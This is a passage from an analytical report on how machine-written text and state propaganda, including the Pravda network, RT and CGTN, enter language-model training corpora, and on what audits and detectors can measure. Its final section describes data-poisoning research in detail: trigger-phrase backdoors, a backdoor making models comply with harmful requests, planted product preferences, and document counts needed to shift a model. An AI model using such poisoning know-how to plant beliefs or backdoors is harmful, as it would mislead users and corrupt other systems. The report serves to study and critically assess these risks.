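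SYNTH, a corpus from the French company PleIAs, goes further by replacing web text entirely. *It's All Training* (2026) describes how the developers expanded 58,698 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers. Models trained on it came close to similar-sized ones that had seen 80 to 700 times as much text, but did markedly worse on tests of broad web knowledge. A model can't learn a fact from SYNTH that the source passages leave out. The developers used every section of the 10,000 most important articles on the main list but only the introductions of the other 40,000, so a disputed account further down one of those pages never reaches the model.

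These projects rewrite human sources once, under supervision, so they show that synthetic text can improve a model but don't test what happens over many generations. Recirculated text may have passed through several models without anyone checking it against a source. The projects' benchmarks also measure general ability, so they would not detect the loss of one side of a political dispute.

### What the theory implies for minority accounts

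Suppose 300 pages attribute the burst dam in Karvenia to sabotage and three attribute it to skipped repairs. Suresh and colleagues give a formula for the chance that an item survives repeated replacement, based on how often it appeared in the original data. If each page counts as one appearance, the repairs account has a 40% chance of surviving ten rounds. An account with 30 pages would have a 99% chance, and the sabotage account is almost certain to survive. If the repairs account vanished, average quality would barely change, since three pages are a negligible part of any corpus, and the model would still write fluently about the dam. *SynthSentry* (2026) similarly notes that language models can remain fluent while becoming less factually accurate as they collapse.

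Chance losses tend to remove rare accounts, whether or not a government published them. Under pure resampling, an account's expected share stays the same from round to round, and its probability of eventually displacing every rival equals its starting share. A government that fills the web with its version benefits because that version starts with a larger share. A Kremlin claim that only a few sites carried might disappear from a model's output, although live search could still find it.

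Low temperature, by contrast, systematically favors the majority. If a model gives one account 80% of the time and a rival 20%, halving the temperature squares both probabilities before rescaling them, which turns 80 to 20 into 94 to 6. A second model that learned only from those answers, and used the same setting, would give the majority account 99.6% of the time. Real answers involve many token choices and real corpora retain older text, so the shift would rarely be this fast. (Experiments that track political slant over several rounds test it directly.)

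Retaining human text protects accounts that people published before chatbots were common, but new events have no such archive. If machine-written pages make up most of the early coverage of an event, there may be little independent human text to retain. In Karvenia, the only newspaper that looked into the repairs blocks crawlers.

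## How much of the web is written by machines

Published estimates of the machine-written share of the web range from about 10% to about 50%, in large part because they count different things. The low estimates cover every page a crawler finds, including pages people wrote long before chatbots existed, while the highest cover only new articles.

### All pages, new pages and new articles

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. A detector found significant signs of AI writing or editing on 10% of the July 2026 pages. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%.

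The second figure is based on far fewer pages, because only 10% to 15% of the pages in each snapshot carry a publication date in their code, according to the methodology of the Pew Research Center, which ran the study. That leaves at most about 1,500 pages from the July 2026 snapshot, some of them older than ChatGPT. News sites and blogs probably date their pages more often than shops do, so the dated pages may not represent new pages in general.

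Dolezal and colleagues (2026) also estimated about 35%, for new English-language pages that the Internet Archive had saved by mid-2025. This agreement is weaker support than it seems because the two figures are a year apart, and the true share probably rose in that time. Both teams also used detectors from the same company, Pangram Labs, and neither corrected its figure for the detector's mistakes.

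The highest estimate comes from Graphite, a marketing firm. Its first study, described in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*, ran 65,000 web addresses through one detector and found that about half of new articles were mostly AI-generated. Graphite's follow-up, *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, averaged the results of three detectors on 55,400 English articles. The AI-generated share reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two, then leveled off. It was 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026.

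A page counted as an article if it had a publication date, at least 100 words and a tag that identifies it to search engines as an article. Publishers who want search traffic have the most reason to add that tag and to produce articles in bulk. Some paywalled sites, whose articles people presumably wrote, block Common Crawl. Both points suggest that machines write less than half of everything people publish.

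The machine-written share of all pages can rise even if the share among new articles stays constant. If a crawl contains 1,000 pages, 100 of them machine-written, and the next crawl adds 200 pages, half of them machine-written, the overall share rises from 10% to almost 17%.

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) counts websites whose informational text is mostly machine-written, judging each site on 15 English pages. Of 117,069 sites that Common Crawl archived between 2020 and July 2026, 7.3% qualified. Among sites that first appeared in the sample in early 2026, 20.9% did. Every page judged had passed a quality filter from Dolma, an open training corpus, so this kind of filter doesn't keep machine-written sites out.

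| Study | What it counted | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---:|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated English pages published since ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages in the Internet Archive, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% |
| He and Govindan | English sites, 2020 to 2026 | 7% |
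| He and Govindan | English sites first seen in early 2026 | 21% |

The studies also use different definitions of machine-written text. Graphite counts articles that are mostly AI-generated, while Bestvater and colleagues also count pages that people wrote and an AI substantially edited.

AI-generated articles seem to make up a smaller share of the articles cited by chatbots that search the web than of new articles overall. In Graphite's earlier research, 18% of the articles that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited were AI-generated, as were 14% of those ranking in Google Search.

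### Why two studies of the same archive disagree

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used the same archive and main detector as Bestvater and colleagues but got a much higher result. The study analyzed 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. It estimates that 24% of all pages and 33% of English-language pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

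One reason is that they excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed about 42% of the pages in the archive. Many of those are login screens and menus, where a detector has little to find. Another is that they adjusted for machine-written text their detectors missed. They say their main detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English pages without the length requirement. The other study's 10% is below that range, although they describe the range as bracketing it, so the choice of pages explains much of the gap but not all of it.

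The rest may come from how strictly each team set the detector. It flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages from before 2022 in the larger study and about 1% of those in the smaller one.

The larger study's choice of pages is more useful for studying training data, because developers also extract the main text and discard very short pages. Its estimates imply that about 11% of pages were machine-written in January 2025. A corpus like Olmo 3's, whose web text stops at the end of 2024, therefore drew on a web with much less machine-written text than today's. Corpora that combine many years of crawls contain an even smaller share, unless their filters select for it. But AI text was twice as common on long pages as on short ones (30% against 15%), so its share of words may exceed its share of pages.

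Visokay and colleagues also found that growth sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 since then. This is compatible with Graphite's plateau, which concerns only new articles. But if articles were typical of new pages, the overall share should have risen more slowly as it approached 50%. The faster growth suggests that AI text is spreading on other kinds of pages, such as those of small businesses, or that people are replacing old pages more quickly.

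### How detectors work

Detectors look for statistical traces of machine writing. Pangram's detectors are classifiers trained on labeled examples of human and AI text. Binoculars, a free alternative, needs no labeled examples. It measures how unlikely a text is according to one language model and divides that by how unlikely one model's predictions are according to another. Machine-written text tends to score low because models tend to choose words that other models also rate as likely.

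Text that is familiar to a language model can also get a low score. He and Govindan's system labeled a site that hosts the Bible as machine-written because language models have effectively memorized the Bible. Official slogans that a government repeats across thousands of pages could cause the same mistake, although none of these studies tested that.

Detectors also miss machine-written text, and this error is growing as models improve. In September 2026, He and Govindan made 67 sites with an updated commercial website builder, and their Binoculars-based system missed all of them. It also missed every test site they made with GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and three other recent models. Pangram's commercial detector correctly classified all 1,320 pages in a separate test, but running it on 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. He and Govindan therefore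 treat their figures as lower bounds.

Visokay and colleagues used Binoculars alongside an open version of Pangram's detector and found it close to useless on ordinary web pages. Their estimate therefore depends mainly on Pangram. So do most of the others in this section, and a flaw common to Pangram's detectors would affect them all. (Graphite's other two detectors gave similar trends, which is some reassurance.)

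### How much of a 10% reading could be error

A *false positive* is a human-written page that a detector flags as AI. Even a low false-positive rate matters when most pages are human-written, because the detector has so many chances to make that mistake. If p is the true share of machine-written pages, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f its false-positive rate, then:

share flagged = s × p + f × (1 − p)

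Suppose a detector flags 1,000 of 10,000 pages, as in the July 2026 sample. The table gives the equation's solutions for false-positive rates of 1% and 4.5%, roughly the rates the two studies observed on old pages. It also compares a detector that catches every machine-written page with one that catches 72%, the open Pangram model's score on one English benchmark.

| False-positive rate | Machine-written pages caught | True share | Wrong flags among the 1,000 |
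|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 100% | 9.1% | 91 |
| 1% | 72% | 12.7% | 87 |
| 4.5% | 100% | 5.8% | 424 |
| 4.5% | 72% | 8.1% | 413 |

Depending on the false-positive rate, therefore, about a tenth or about two fifths of the flags are wrong. The rate matters much less when the measured share of machine-written text is high. The detector in Graphite's first study wrongly flagged 4.2% of human-written articles, and correcting for that would lower a measured share of 50% only to about 48%.

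Nearly every flag on a page from before ChatGPT must be a mistake, so these pages can be used to measure the detector's false-positive rate. In the samples that Bestvater and colleagues took from 2021 and 2022, the detector flagged about 1% of .com pages and even fewer .edu and .gov pages. The first two rows of the table therefore apply to their study, and most of the 10% they found is machine-written.

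Testing a detector on pages that predate ChatGPT is better than relying on its advertised accuracy. Visokay and colleagues set their detector to wrongly flag 1% of human-written benchmark texts, but it flagged 4.5% of old English pages and 28.5% of old bilingual ones. The false flags clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. Without a correction for these errors, over a quarter of bilingual pages would have been classified as AI-written years before ChatGPT.

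Testing a detector on old pages doesn't show how much machine-written text it misses, or whether its false-positive rate has changed since those pages were written. The rate may have changed because people have picked up phrases from chatbots. Visokay and colleagues let the detectors' accuracy change once, after 2021. When they assumed no change, their estimate for August 2026 rose from 24% to 28%. In a small pilot where the false-positive rate could keep drifting, it fell to between 9% and 22%. Their reported range of 22.9% to 24.4% doesn't include this uncertainty.

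### What the estimates say about political text

For government websites, these studies report only on .gov, which belongs to public bodies in the United States. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on about 1% of .gov pages in 2026, or roughly five of 669. Visokay and colleagues estimate 5.8%. Neither figure applies to Russian or Chinese state media, whose sites use other domains.

The evidence on news is better. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran 186,507 articles from the summer of 2025 through the detector Pangram, which labeled 9.1% of them as partly or wholly AI-generated. The rate was only 4.3% for stories about conflict and war, but 27.7% for weather. It was 1.7% at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. An outside test had put Pangram's false-positive rate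 at 0.08%, so false positives should explain little of these results.

At the New York Times, Washington Post and Wall Street Journal, Pangram flagged 4.5% of opinion articles as containing AI text, compared with 0.7% of news articles from the same period. US senators and governors were among the bylined authors of the flagged pieces. Politicians' partly machine-written arguments can therefore reach the web through respected newspapers, without any covert network.

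The evidence on other languages is inconsistent. Russell and colleagues found AI use in 31% of non-English articles but only 8% of English ones, mostly because of Spanish-language outlets in the United States. Visokay and colleagues found the reverse on the wider web, with an estimate of 17% for pages containing no English. That estimate is uncertain because their detector caught only 36% of the machine-written text in a non-English benchmark, and more than half of the non-English pages were in languages the team had no test data for.

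Machine translation also makes machine-written text harder to count. Russell and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate 300 newspaper articles from English into 12 languages and ran the detector again. The result was the same 83% of the time, and when it changed, translation had usually hidden AI use rather than created a false sign of it. A detector would therefore probably classify much of the Pravda network's translated output as human-written, so the network's millions of articles may add little to the estimates in this section.

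*Beyond Speculation* (Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) came closest to measuring machine-written propaganda. The study examined multilingual social media posts that professional fact-checkers had investigated. Its detectors flagged 0.93% of the posts from 2021 as machine-written, 1.85% of those from 2023 and 2.15% of those from early 2024. They also flagged 3.16% of a collection of Facebook posts about the war in Gaza, including more than 10% of the French posts.

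Macko and colleagues are confident that at least 1.7% of the 2023 posts were machine-written, because at least 93% of the detectors' flags were correct in tests. But at least half of the texts in those tests were machine-written, and a far larger share of the flags will be wrong where such text is rare. If the flags from 2021 were all mistakes, about half of those from 2023 probably were too. The detectors also missed half of the machine-written posts in a social media test. These two errors may roughly cancel out, so the true share could be close to 2% even though many individual flags are wrong.

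These figures cover disputed posts in general, many of which have nothing to do with a government. They also come from social media, which Common Crawl mostly doesn't include.

Most machine-written websites seem to exist to make money. In a study by He and Govindan, 80% of them showed a clear financial motive, compared with 60% of other sites. One group of 32 nearly identical sites looked much like a covert propaganda network, but its articles linked to sites that pay a Russian service called SAPE for a better search ranking. A search for machine-written networks will therefore turn up many with no political purpose.

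None of these studies measures how much synthetic text carries state narratives. Researchers would need to identify both machine-written pages and state narratives in the same sample, in the languages the governments use. The overall percentages of machine-written text can't substitute for this, because a few dozen pages can fill a data void without noticeably changing those percentages.

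## How much state-made text enters training corpora

Researchers can count state media in a corpus more reliably than machine-written text, because they can identify state outlets by their known web addresses instead of guessing from the prose. Two audits from 2026 searched by address. DFRLab searched the raw Common Crawl archive for sites belonging to influence operations, some of which also have known addresses. Li and colleagues searched FineWeb, which developers can train on directly, for the state media of 136 countries.

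### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

In November 2024, the whole Common Crawl archive contained 37 articles from the Pravda network's English-language site. A year later it contained about 40,000. DFRLab attributes the growth partly to the site's robots.txt file and sitemap, which make its pages easy to copy. It thinks Common Crawl's software also came to rate the site as more valuable.

The increase is steep, but 40,000 pages is still a small number. A monthly crawl collects about 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in the same crawl, they would be one page in 50,000. The network's site for American readers also publishes much faster than Common Crawl copies it. At its pace in early 2025, it would publish 40,000 articles in just over three weeks.

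The 40,000 Pravda pages would still have to pass a developer's filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that only about 7% of web pages with comment sections passed the filters used for Olmo 3. At that rate, fewer than 3,000 of the Pravda pages would remain, though news articles may pass more or less often than pages with comments.

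The count covers only English. DFRLab expects the network to have more influence in other languages, where models have less training text, but gives no figures for them.

### What Llama could recite

DFRLab chose Llama 3.1 405B Base for its completion tests because assistant training can hide what a model has memorized, and few base models of that size are public.

| Material | In Common Crawl | Llama's completion |
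|---|---|---|
| RT article alleging American biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Press release from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster | Readable text | Almost word for word |
| Doppelgänger's site, Reliable Russian News | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No match |
| Glassbridge news articles | Pages without article text | No match |
| Pravda network | 37 English articles by November 2024 | Not tested |

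The tests omit the Pravda network because Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. A failure by Llama to complete those articles would have revealed nothing. Olmo 3 would be little help either, since its web data stops at the end of 2024, when Common Crawl had barely begun to copy the network's English site. A useful test needs a large base model trained on crawls from 2025 or later.

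The CGTN press release promoted a documentary about the Iraq War, timed for the American-led Summit for Democracy in March 2023. Common Crawl can read the paid press releases on Glassbridge sites because they are plain text, but it can't read the sites' news articles. Llama also reproduced phone numbers and web addresses from the announcements of public relations firms linked to Glassbridge. But the commercial service PR Newswire carried the CGTN release too, so Llama may have learned it from a site outside the network.

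DFRLab takes the Doppelgänger result as evidence that a page can be in Common Crawl without reaching a model's training data. That is possible, since Meta filters its data, but a lack of repetition might also explain the result. Models reproduce text best when it appears many times in their training data. Common Crawl captured the RT article repeatedly, whereas the 10,000 Doppelgänger pages may include only one or two captures of any given article.

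### Whether training data is "already compromised"

DFRLab's tests support the claim that state-made text reached the training data of at least one major American model, but they do not show that any text from the Pravda network did. DFRLab goes further, concluding that training data "has already been compromised" and that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly skew" future answers. It bases that prediction on page counts, not on answers from any model.

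The two political texts that Llama reproduced came from RT and CGTN, which publish under their own names. The disguised articles from Doppelgänger and Glassbridge left no detectable trace. This favors the view that ordinary state media have more influence than covert networks on models trained on data up to 2023. It doesn't show whether the same is true of newer models, because the Pravda network's growth in the archive came later.

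### State media from 136 countries

Li and colleagues started with the outlets listed in the State Media Monitor database. They had a language model propose web addresses for each outlet and checked these by hand, which left 1,183 addresses. They then extracted every page in FineWeb and FineWeb2 that came from those addresses. For most of their analysis, they reduced the database's seven levels of state control to two, "controlled" and "independent".

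Counting by web address misses state text on other sites, where Waight and colleagues found most of their Chinese matches. It also leaves out official websites that aren't news outlets. According to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a companion page to their study, two official Chinese domains alone supply 1.65% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX.

Many pages from state outlets don't carry a state narrative. Li and colleagues extracted, for example, a Qatari newspaper's report on a draw in English soccer's FA Cup, a South African article about a Nigerian singer's new album, and an Azerbaijani state news agency article about honey. The audit therefore measures how much text state outlets contribute to a corpus, not how much propaganda it contains.

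In English, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Yet all state media together made up only 0.2% to 0.6% of English pages in any crawl. Multiplying the two sets of figures gives the approximate share of all English pages that came from each type of outlet:

| Crawl | All state media | Controlled | Independent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mid-2013 | 0.36% | 0.14% | 0.22% |
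| January 2017 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Mid-2025 | 0.19% | 0.18% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets' share of English pages was only slightly larger in 2025 than in 2013, but less than half of what it was in 2017. The main change since 2017 is that independent public broadcasters have almost disappeared from these pages, falling to about one page in 9,000.

The shift happened in two steps. In 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled while the number from independent outlets held steady. In 2024, the number from independent outlets fell several-fold while the number from controlled outlets changed much less. Li and colleagues attribute the second step to publishers blocking crawlers from their sites.

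Part of the 93% comes from a change of label. In 2025, State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, from independent to controlled. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year, so even a Voice of America article from 2013 counts as controlled. This affects a lot of text, since the United States has about 9.2 million English pages labeled as controlled, more than Russia's 8.26 million.

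With labels from 2022, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82%. The relabeling therefore raises all the figures, but most of the increase remains without it. "Controlled" is also a broad category, which covers the state media of Singapore, Qatar and South Africa as well as those of Russia and China.

### Publishers that block crawlers

For *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) collected the robots.txt files of the million most visited websites in September 2025. They found that 10.6% of the sites disallowed OpenAI's training crawler and 9.5% disallowed Common Crawl's.

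News outlets block crawlers much more often. Of 3,668 outlets rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check, 34.2% blocked OpenAI's crawler. The rate was 55.4% for outlets rated high for factual reporting, 8.4% for those rated mixed and 3.7% for those rated low. A crawler that obeys these blocks can therefore collect text from nearly all the outlets rated low but fewer than half of those rated high.

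The gap in blocking between sites with politically mixed audiences and those with strongly partisan audiences seems to be recent. In September 2022, about 3% of each group blocked Common Crawl. By 2025, 18.5% of sites with mixed audiences blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with about 7% of those with partisan audiences, and the pattern for Common Crawl was similar.

As one would expect, the share of FineWeb's text from highly rated news outlets fell from 0.46% in 2020 to 0.26% in 2025, while the share from sites with strongly partisan audiences rose. The size of that rise is uncertain, because it was 12% on one of the paper's measures and more than 40% on another. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that blocking caused either change. Growth in the rest of the web could also have reduced the share of reliable news.

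When newspapers that contradict a government block crawlers, the government's share of the collected text grows even if it publishes nothing more. Quality filters may not reveal the loss. The proportion of FineWeb text that scored high enough for its educational subset rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterward, but the score measures how educational a page seems, not whether anyone checked the facts.

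The loss mainly affects coverage of recent events, since developers can still use old crawls. More than 20% of the text that FineWeb-Edu took from crawls before 2024 came from sites that now block Common Crawl. Large companies can also pay for access. The Wall Street Journal, The Times of London and Le Monde, for example, have licensing deals with OpenAI and so admit its crawlers while blocking others. Large companies may therefore train their models on more reliable news than FineWeb contains, an option that developers who depend on open data don't have.

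### Languages with little other text

State media make up a much larger share of the text in some other languages. Li and colleagues calculated the share of FineWeb2 pages that come from state outlets in each language, including:

| Language | All pages | From state media | Controlled outlets' part of the state media pages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 62.8% |
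| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

(Most of the remaining state media pages in Uyghur, Turkmen and Belarusian come from outlets that the database hasn't labeled.)

The Uyghur share is more than 90 times the English one, but it amounts to only about 30,000 pages. In a language with so little text online, one or two newsrooms can supply much of the text a model learns from. This matches Waight and colleagues' prediction that institutions have the most influence in languages that are scarce in training data. But the figures combine every government that publishes in a language, so they don't measure the influence of any single one.

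A site's presence in a crawl is a poor guide to how much text it contributes. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) found content from 325 of 326 Chinese government and state media sites in Common Crawl, according to a summary by Lantern, but state outlets supply only 0.2% of Chinese pages in FineWeb2. That share is low partly because it counts pages by web address. Waight and colleagues looked for state wording instead and found it in 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX.

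### Russian state outlets and the Pravda network

FineWeb contains 8.26 million English pages from Russian state outlets, about 200 times the number of English Pravda pages in Common Crawl. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because the first covers twelve years of crawls and includes the same page many times. Across all countries, the 79 million English state media pages come from 21 million distinct addresses. If Russian pages repeat at the average rate, about 2.2 million of them are distinct, which is 55 times the number of Pravda pages.

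Accounting for filtering would instead raise the ratio of Russian state media pages to Pravda pages, because the state media pages had already passed FineWeb's filters, while DFRLab counted Pravda pages before any filtering. If only 7% of the Pravda pages survived, the ratio would be closer to 800 to 1. By either figure, openly published Russian state media greatly outweighed the Pravda network in English through 2025. But the network is growing fast, and nobody has published the same comparison for other languages.

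The ratio compares publishers, not claims, many of which the Pravda network copies from RT and TASS anyway.

Russia also has about 50 times as many English state media pages in FineWeb as Ukraine. To compare what the two countries' state-controlled outlets cover, Li and colleagues had language models extract factual statements from 269,001 articles and grouped the statements into topics. More than 1,100 of the 1,476 English topics contained only statements from Russian outlets. On most topics concerning Crimea, Russian outlets supplied 95% to 99% of the statements.

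The balance was much closer in articles written in Russian and Ukrainian. Russian outlets supplied 65% of the statements about the 2014 referendum in Crimea, and Ukrainian outlets supplied 68% of those about the Mejlis, the representative body of the Crimean Tatars. Where both sides covered an event, their accounts often conflicted. Russian articles on the referendum reported the turnout and a vote of about 97% for joining Russia, while Ukrainian ones stressed that it was held under military pressure.

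These percentages leave out private news organizations, which also write about Crimea in English, so they don't mean that 95% of FineWeb's text on the subject comes from Russia. Li and colleagues acknowledge that state media's share of news pages would be more informative than its share of all pages, but didn't calculate it.

### Left and right in open corpora

Other audits classify documents by content instead of source. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled four English pretraining corpora, two of them used for Olmo 3. They had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with one of the models breaking ties. On average, 5.4% of documents leaned left or right, with 1.7 to 2.5 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

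About 54 of every 1,000 English pages take a recognizable left or right position, and about two come from a state outlet. The two counts come from different corpora, so the comparison is rough. State media are a tiny share of English web text, but a larger share of its political text.

The team also compared the corpora with the models trained on them. For eight policy issues, such as welfare and migration, they scored the stance of each corpus as

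stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of documents that support a policy and O the number that oppose it. They then asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 statements, for example that childcare should be free at least three days a week. The stances of the corpora and the models had an average correlation of 0.88.

Ceron and colleagues don't claim that this proves causation, and the evidence is weaker than it looks. Each correlation is based on only eight issues. The four corpora also have very similar stances, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model would probably match a corpus it had never seen almost as well as the one it was trained on.

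*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) reports a similar slant in C4, an older cleaned version of Common Crawl that Google used for models such as T5 and PaLM. Its researchers had a language model judge documents on 15 topics from the viewpoints of several invented people. The documents leaned left on social questions such as abortion and gay rights but were fairly balanced on economic ones. Fine-tuning experiments gave some evidence that the slant can carry over into a model's answers.

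Neither audit is a good way to find state narratives. Ceron and colleagues had their classifiers look for partisan American vocabulary, such as "death tax" on the right and "estate tax" on the left. An article blaming foreign saboteurs for a burst dam contains no such vocabulary, so the classifiers would probably label it neutral, as they would a recipe or product review.

Searching a whole corpus for particular claims is now practical. Altemir Marinas and colleagues built a search index for 1.5 terabytes of FineWeb2 in German, French, Italian and Swiss German, and most searches took a fraction of a second. They mention the Pravda network as a reason for building such tools, but used the index to look for slurs and other offensive words.

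They also searched for misinformation in part of an English corpus selected for educational value. The top results for "vaccines cause autism" included pages that promoted the claim and pages that refuted it. Counting a state narrative this way has the same problem, because the search finds an RT article and a fact-check of it equally well, and someone has to tell them apart.

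## How many documents it takes to change what a model says

The number of state-made pages in a corpus is hard to interpret without knowing how many pages it takes to change a model's answers. The figure usually cited, 250 documents, comes from an October 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and university researchers. That study planted a habit of producing gibberish rather than a belief. Later experiments with planted claims suggest that a fairly small amount of text can change how a model describes an event, at least when little other text competes with it. There is much less evidence that the change survives assistant training.

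### What the 250 documents did

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. Each document consisted of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They aimed to create a *backdoor*, a behavior that appears only when a prompt contains the trigger.

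With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size wrote normally until a prompt contained the trigger, and then produced gibberish. With 100, the backdoor didn't work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, but were about equally effective in both. In this experiment, the attack's success depended on the number of documents rather than their percentage of the corpus. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage, which gets harder as corpora grow.

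The result doesn't carry over directly to beliefs. A trigger phrase presumably appears nowhere else in the corpus, so no clean text teaches the model a different response to it, whereas a claim about an event may have to compete with other accounts of the same event. The team also planted a backdoor that made a partly trained model switch from English to German, and another that made an assistant comply with harmful requests, but both needed a trigger too, and none of the experiments planted a claim.

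DFRLab's article on Russian propaganda cites the study as evidence that 250 documents can "compromise the answers" of very large models. The documents affect only answers to prompts that contain the trigger, which nobody asking about Ukraine would type. The models in the study were also not very large. The largest had 13 billion parameters, while the Llama model that DFRLab tested has 405 billion.

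DFRLab adds that full retraining is the only fix. But Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, and they think it might eventually remove some backdoors. They didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive realistic assistant training.

### Planted preferences and false comparisons

An earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), did plant claims, but at a much higher dose. The team pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1%, or 100 million tokens, was planted text. This text consisted of invented chats in which an assistant always preferred one product to its rival, such as HP printers to Epson ones, or gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison. There were 50 comparisons of each kind, each with 40 questions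 used in training and 10 others kept for testing.

After assistant training, the poisoned models still favored the planted answers more often than clean models did. One 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas was slightly smaller than California and gave false areas for both.

This is good evidence that a planted falsehood can survive assistant training, but the dose was very large. The 100 comparisons had only 4,000 training questions in total, so each short chat must have appeared hundreds of times to fill 100 million tokens. Zhang and colleagues tried lower doses only with a gibberish backdoor, so their finding that it survived at 0.001% of tokens doesn't apply to claims.

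Graf and colleagues tested whether lower doses could give a model a preference. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on Olmo 3's filtered web text, and mixed in short texts that favored Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. Each model received texts about one of these pairs. The test had 20 new questions per pair, each with two answers that were identical except for swapped company names. The score is the percentage of questions on which the model assigned a higher probability to the answer favoring the same company as the added texts, so a model with no preference should score about 50%.

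The results for the largest model, averaged over the three pairs, were:

| Planted share of tokens | Planted tokens | Score before assistant training | Score after |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 520,000 | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 5.2 million | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 52 million | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Even the lowest dose shifted the base model's answers by 11 percentage points. Assistant training on clean examples then removed most of the effect at every dose. With so few test questions, the remaining 2 or 3 points could be noise.

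These planted texts carried "User" and "Assistant" labels, which news articles don't have. When the team removed the labels and used the highest dose, the largest base model still shifted by 18 points, but no effect remained after assistant training.

Smaller models kept more of the effect after assistant training. At the highest dose, the 65-million-parameter model retained 40% of its shift, while the largest retained 14%. If this trend continued, little would remain in a commercial model. However, Zhang and colleagues tested models up to 7 billion parameters and saw no clear relationship between size and planted beliefs. The two teams used different assistant training, so their results may differ for reasons unrelated to size.

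### Count or share

Graf and colleagues report their doses as shares of the corpus, but their results for base models fit the number of planted tokens better. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same share represents far more text for a larger model. At a share of 0.001%, the shift was 3 points in the smallest model and 11 in the largest, which received 20 times as many planted tokens. Models that received similar numbers of planted tokens shifted by similar amounts, even when the shares differed tenfold:

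| Model size (parameters) | Planted share | Planted tokens | Shift in base model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

This suggests that the pattern Souly and colleagues found for gibberish also holds for simple preferences, at least before assistant training. But all of these models are tiny by commercial standards, and nobody has checked whether the pattern holds for political claims in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

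The choice between count and share makes a huge difference to how many pages it would take to influence a large model. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens, and Karvenia's government has published articles of 1,000 tokens each that deal only with the supposed sabotage of its dam. The number of articles that match a given share is:

articles = share × tokens in the corpus ÷ tokens per article

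The lowest dose that Graf and colleagues tested was 0.00001 of the corpus, or 520,000 tokens. If the share is what matters, matching that dose in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would take 0.00001 × 10 trillion ÷ 1,000 = 100,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each. If the count is what matters, it would take only 520 articles, whatever the size of the corpus.

Both figures are probably too low, because the planted texts in the experiment were only about 50 tokens long and did nothing but promote one company. The lowest dose therefore contained roughly 10,000 endorsements. If each Karvenian page mentioned the sabotage in one 50-token passage, matching that dose would take about 10,000 pages by count and 2 million by share. The 40,000 or so English Pravda pages in Common Crawl fall between the count and share estimates in both the original and the revised figures, but they cover many different claims.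 All of these estimates count only pages that remain after filtering, and they are for an 11-point shift in a base model.

### Competition from true text

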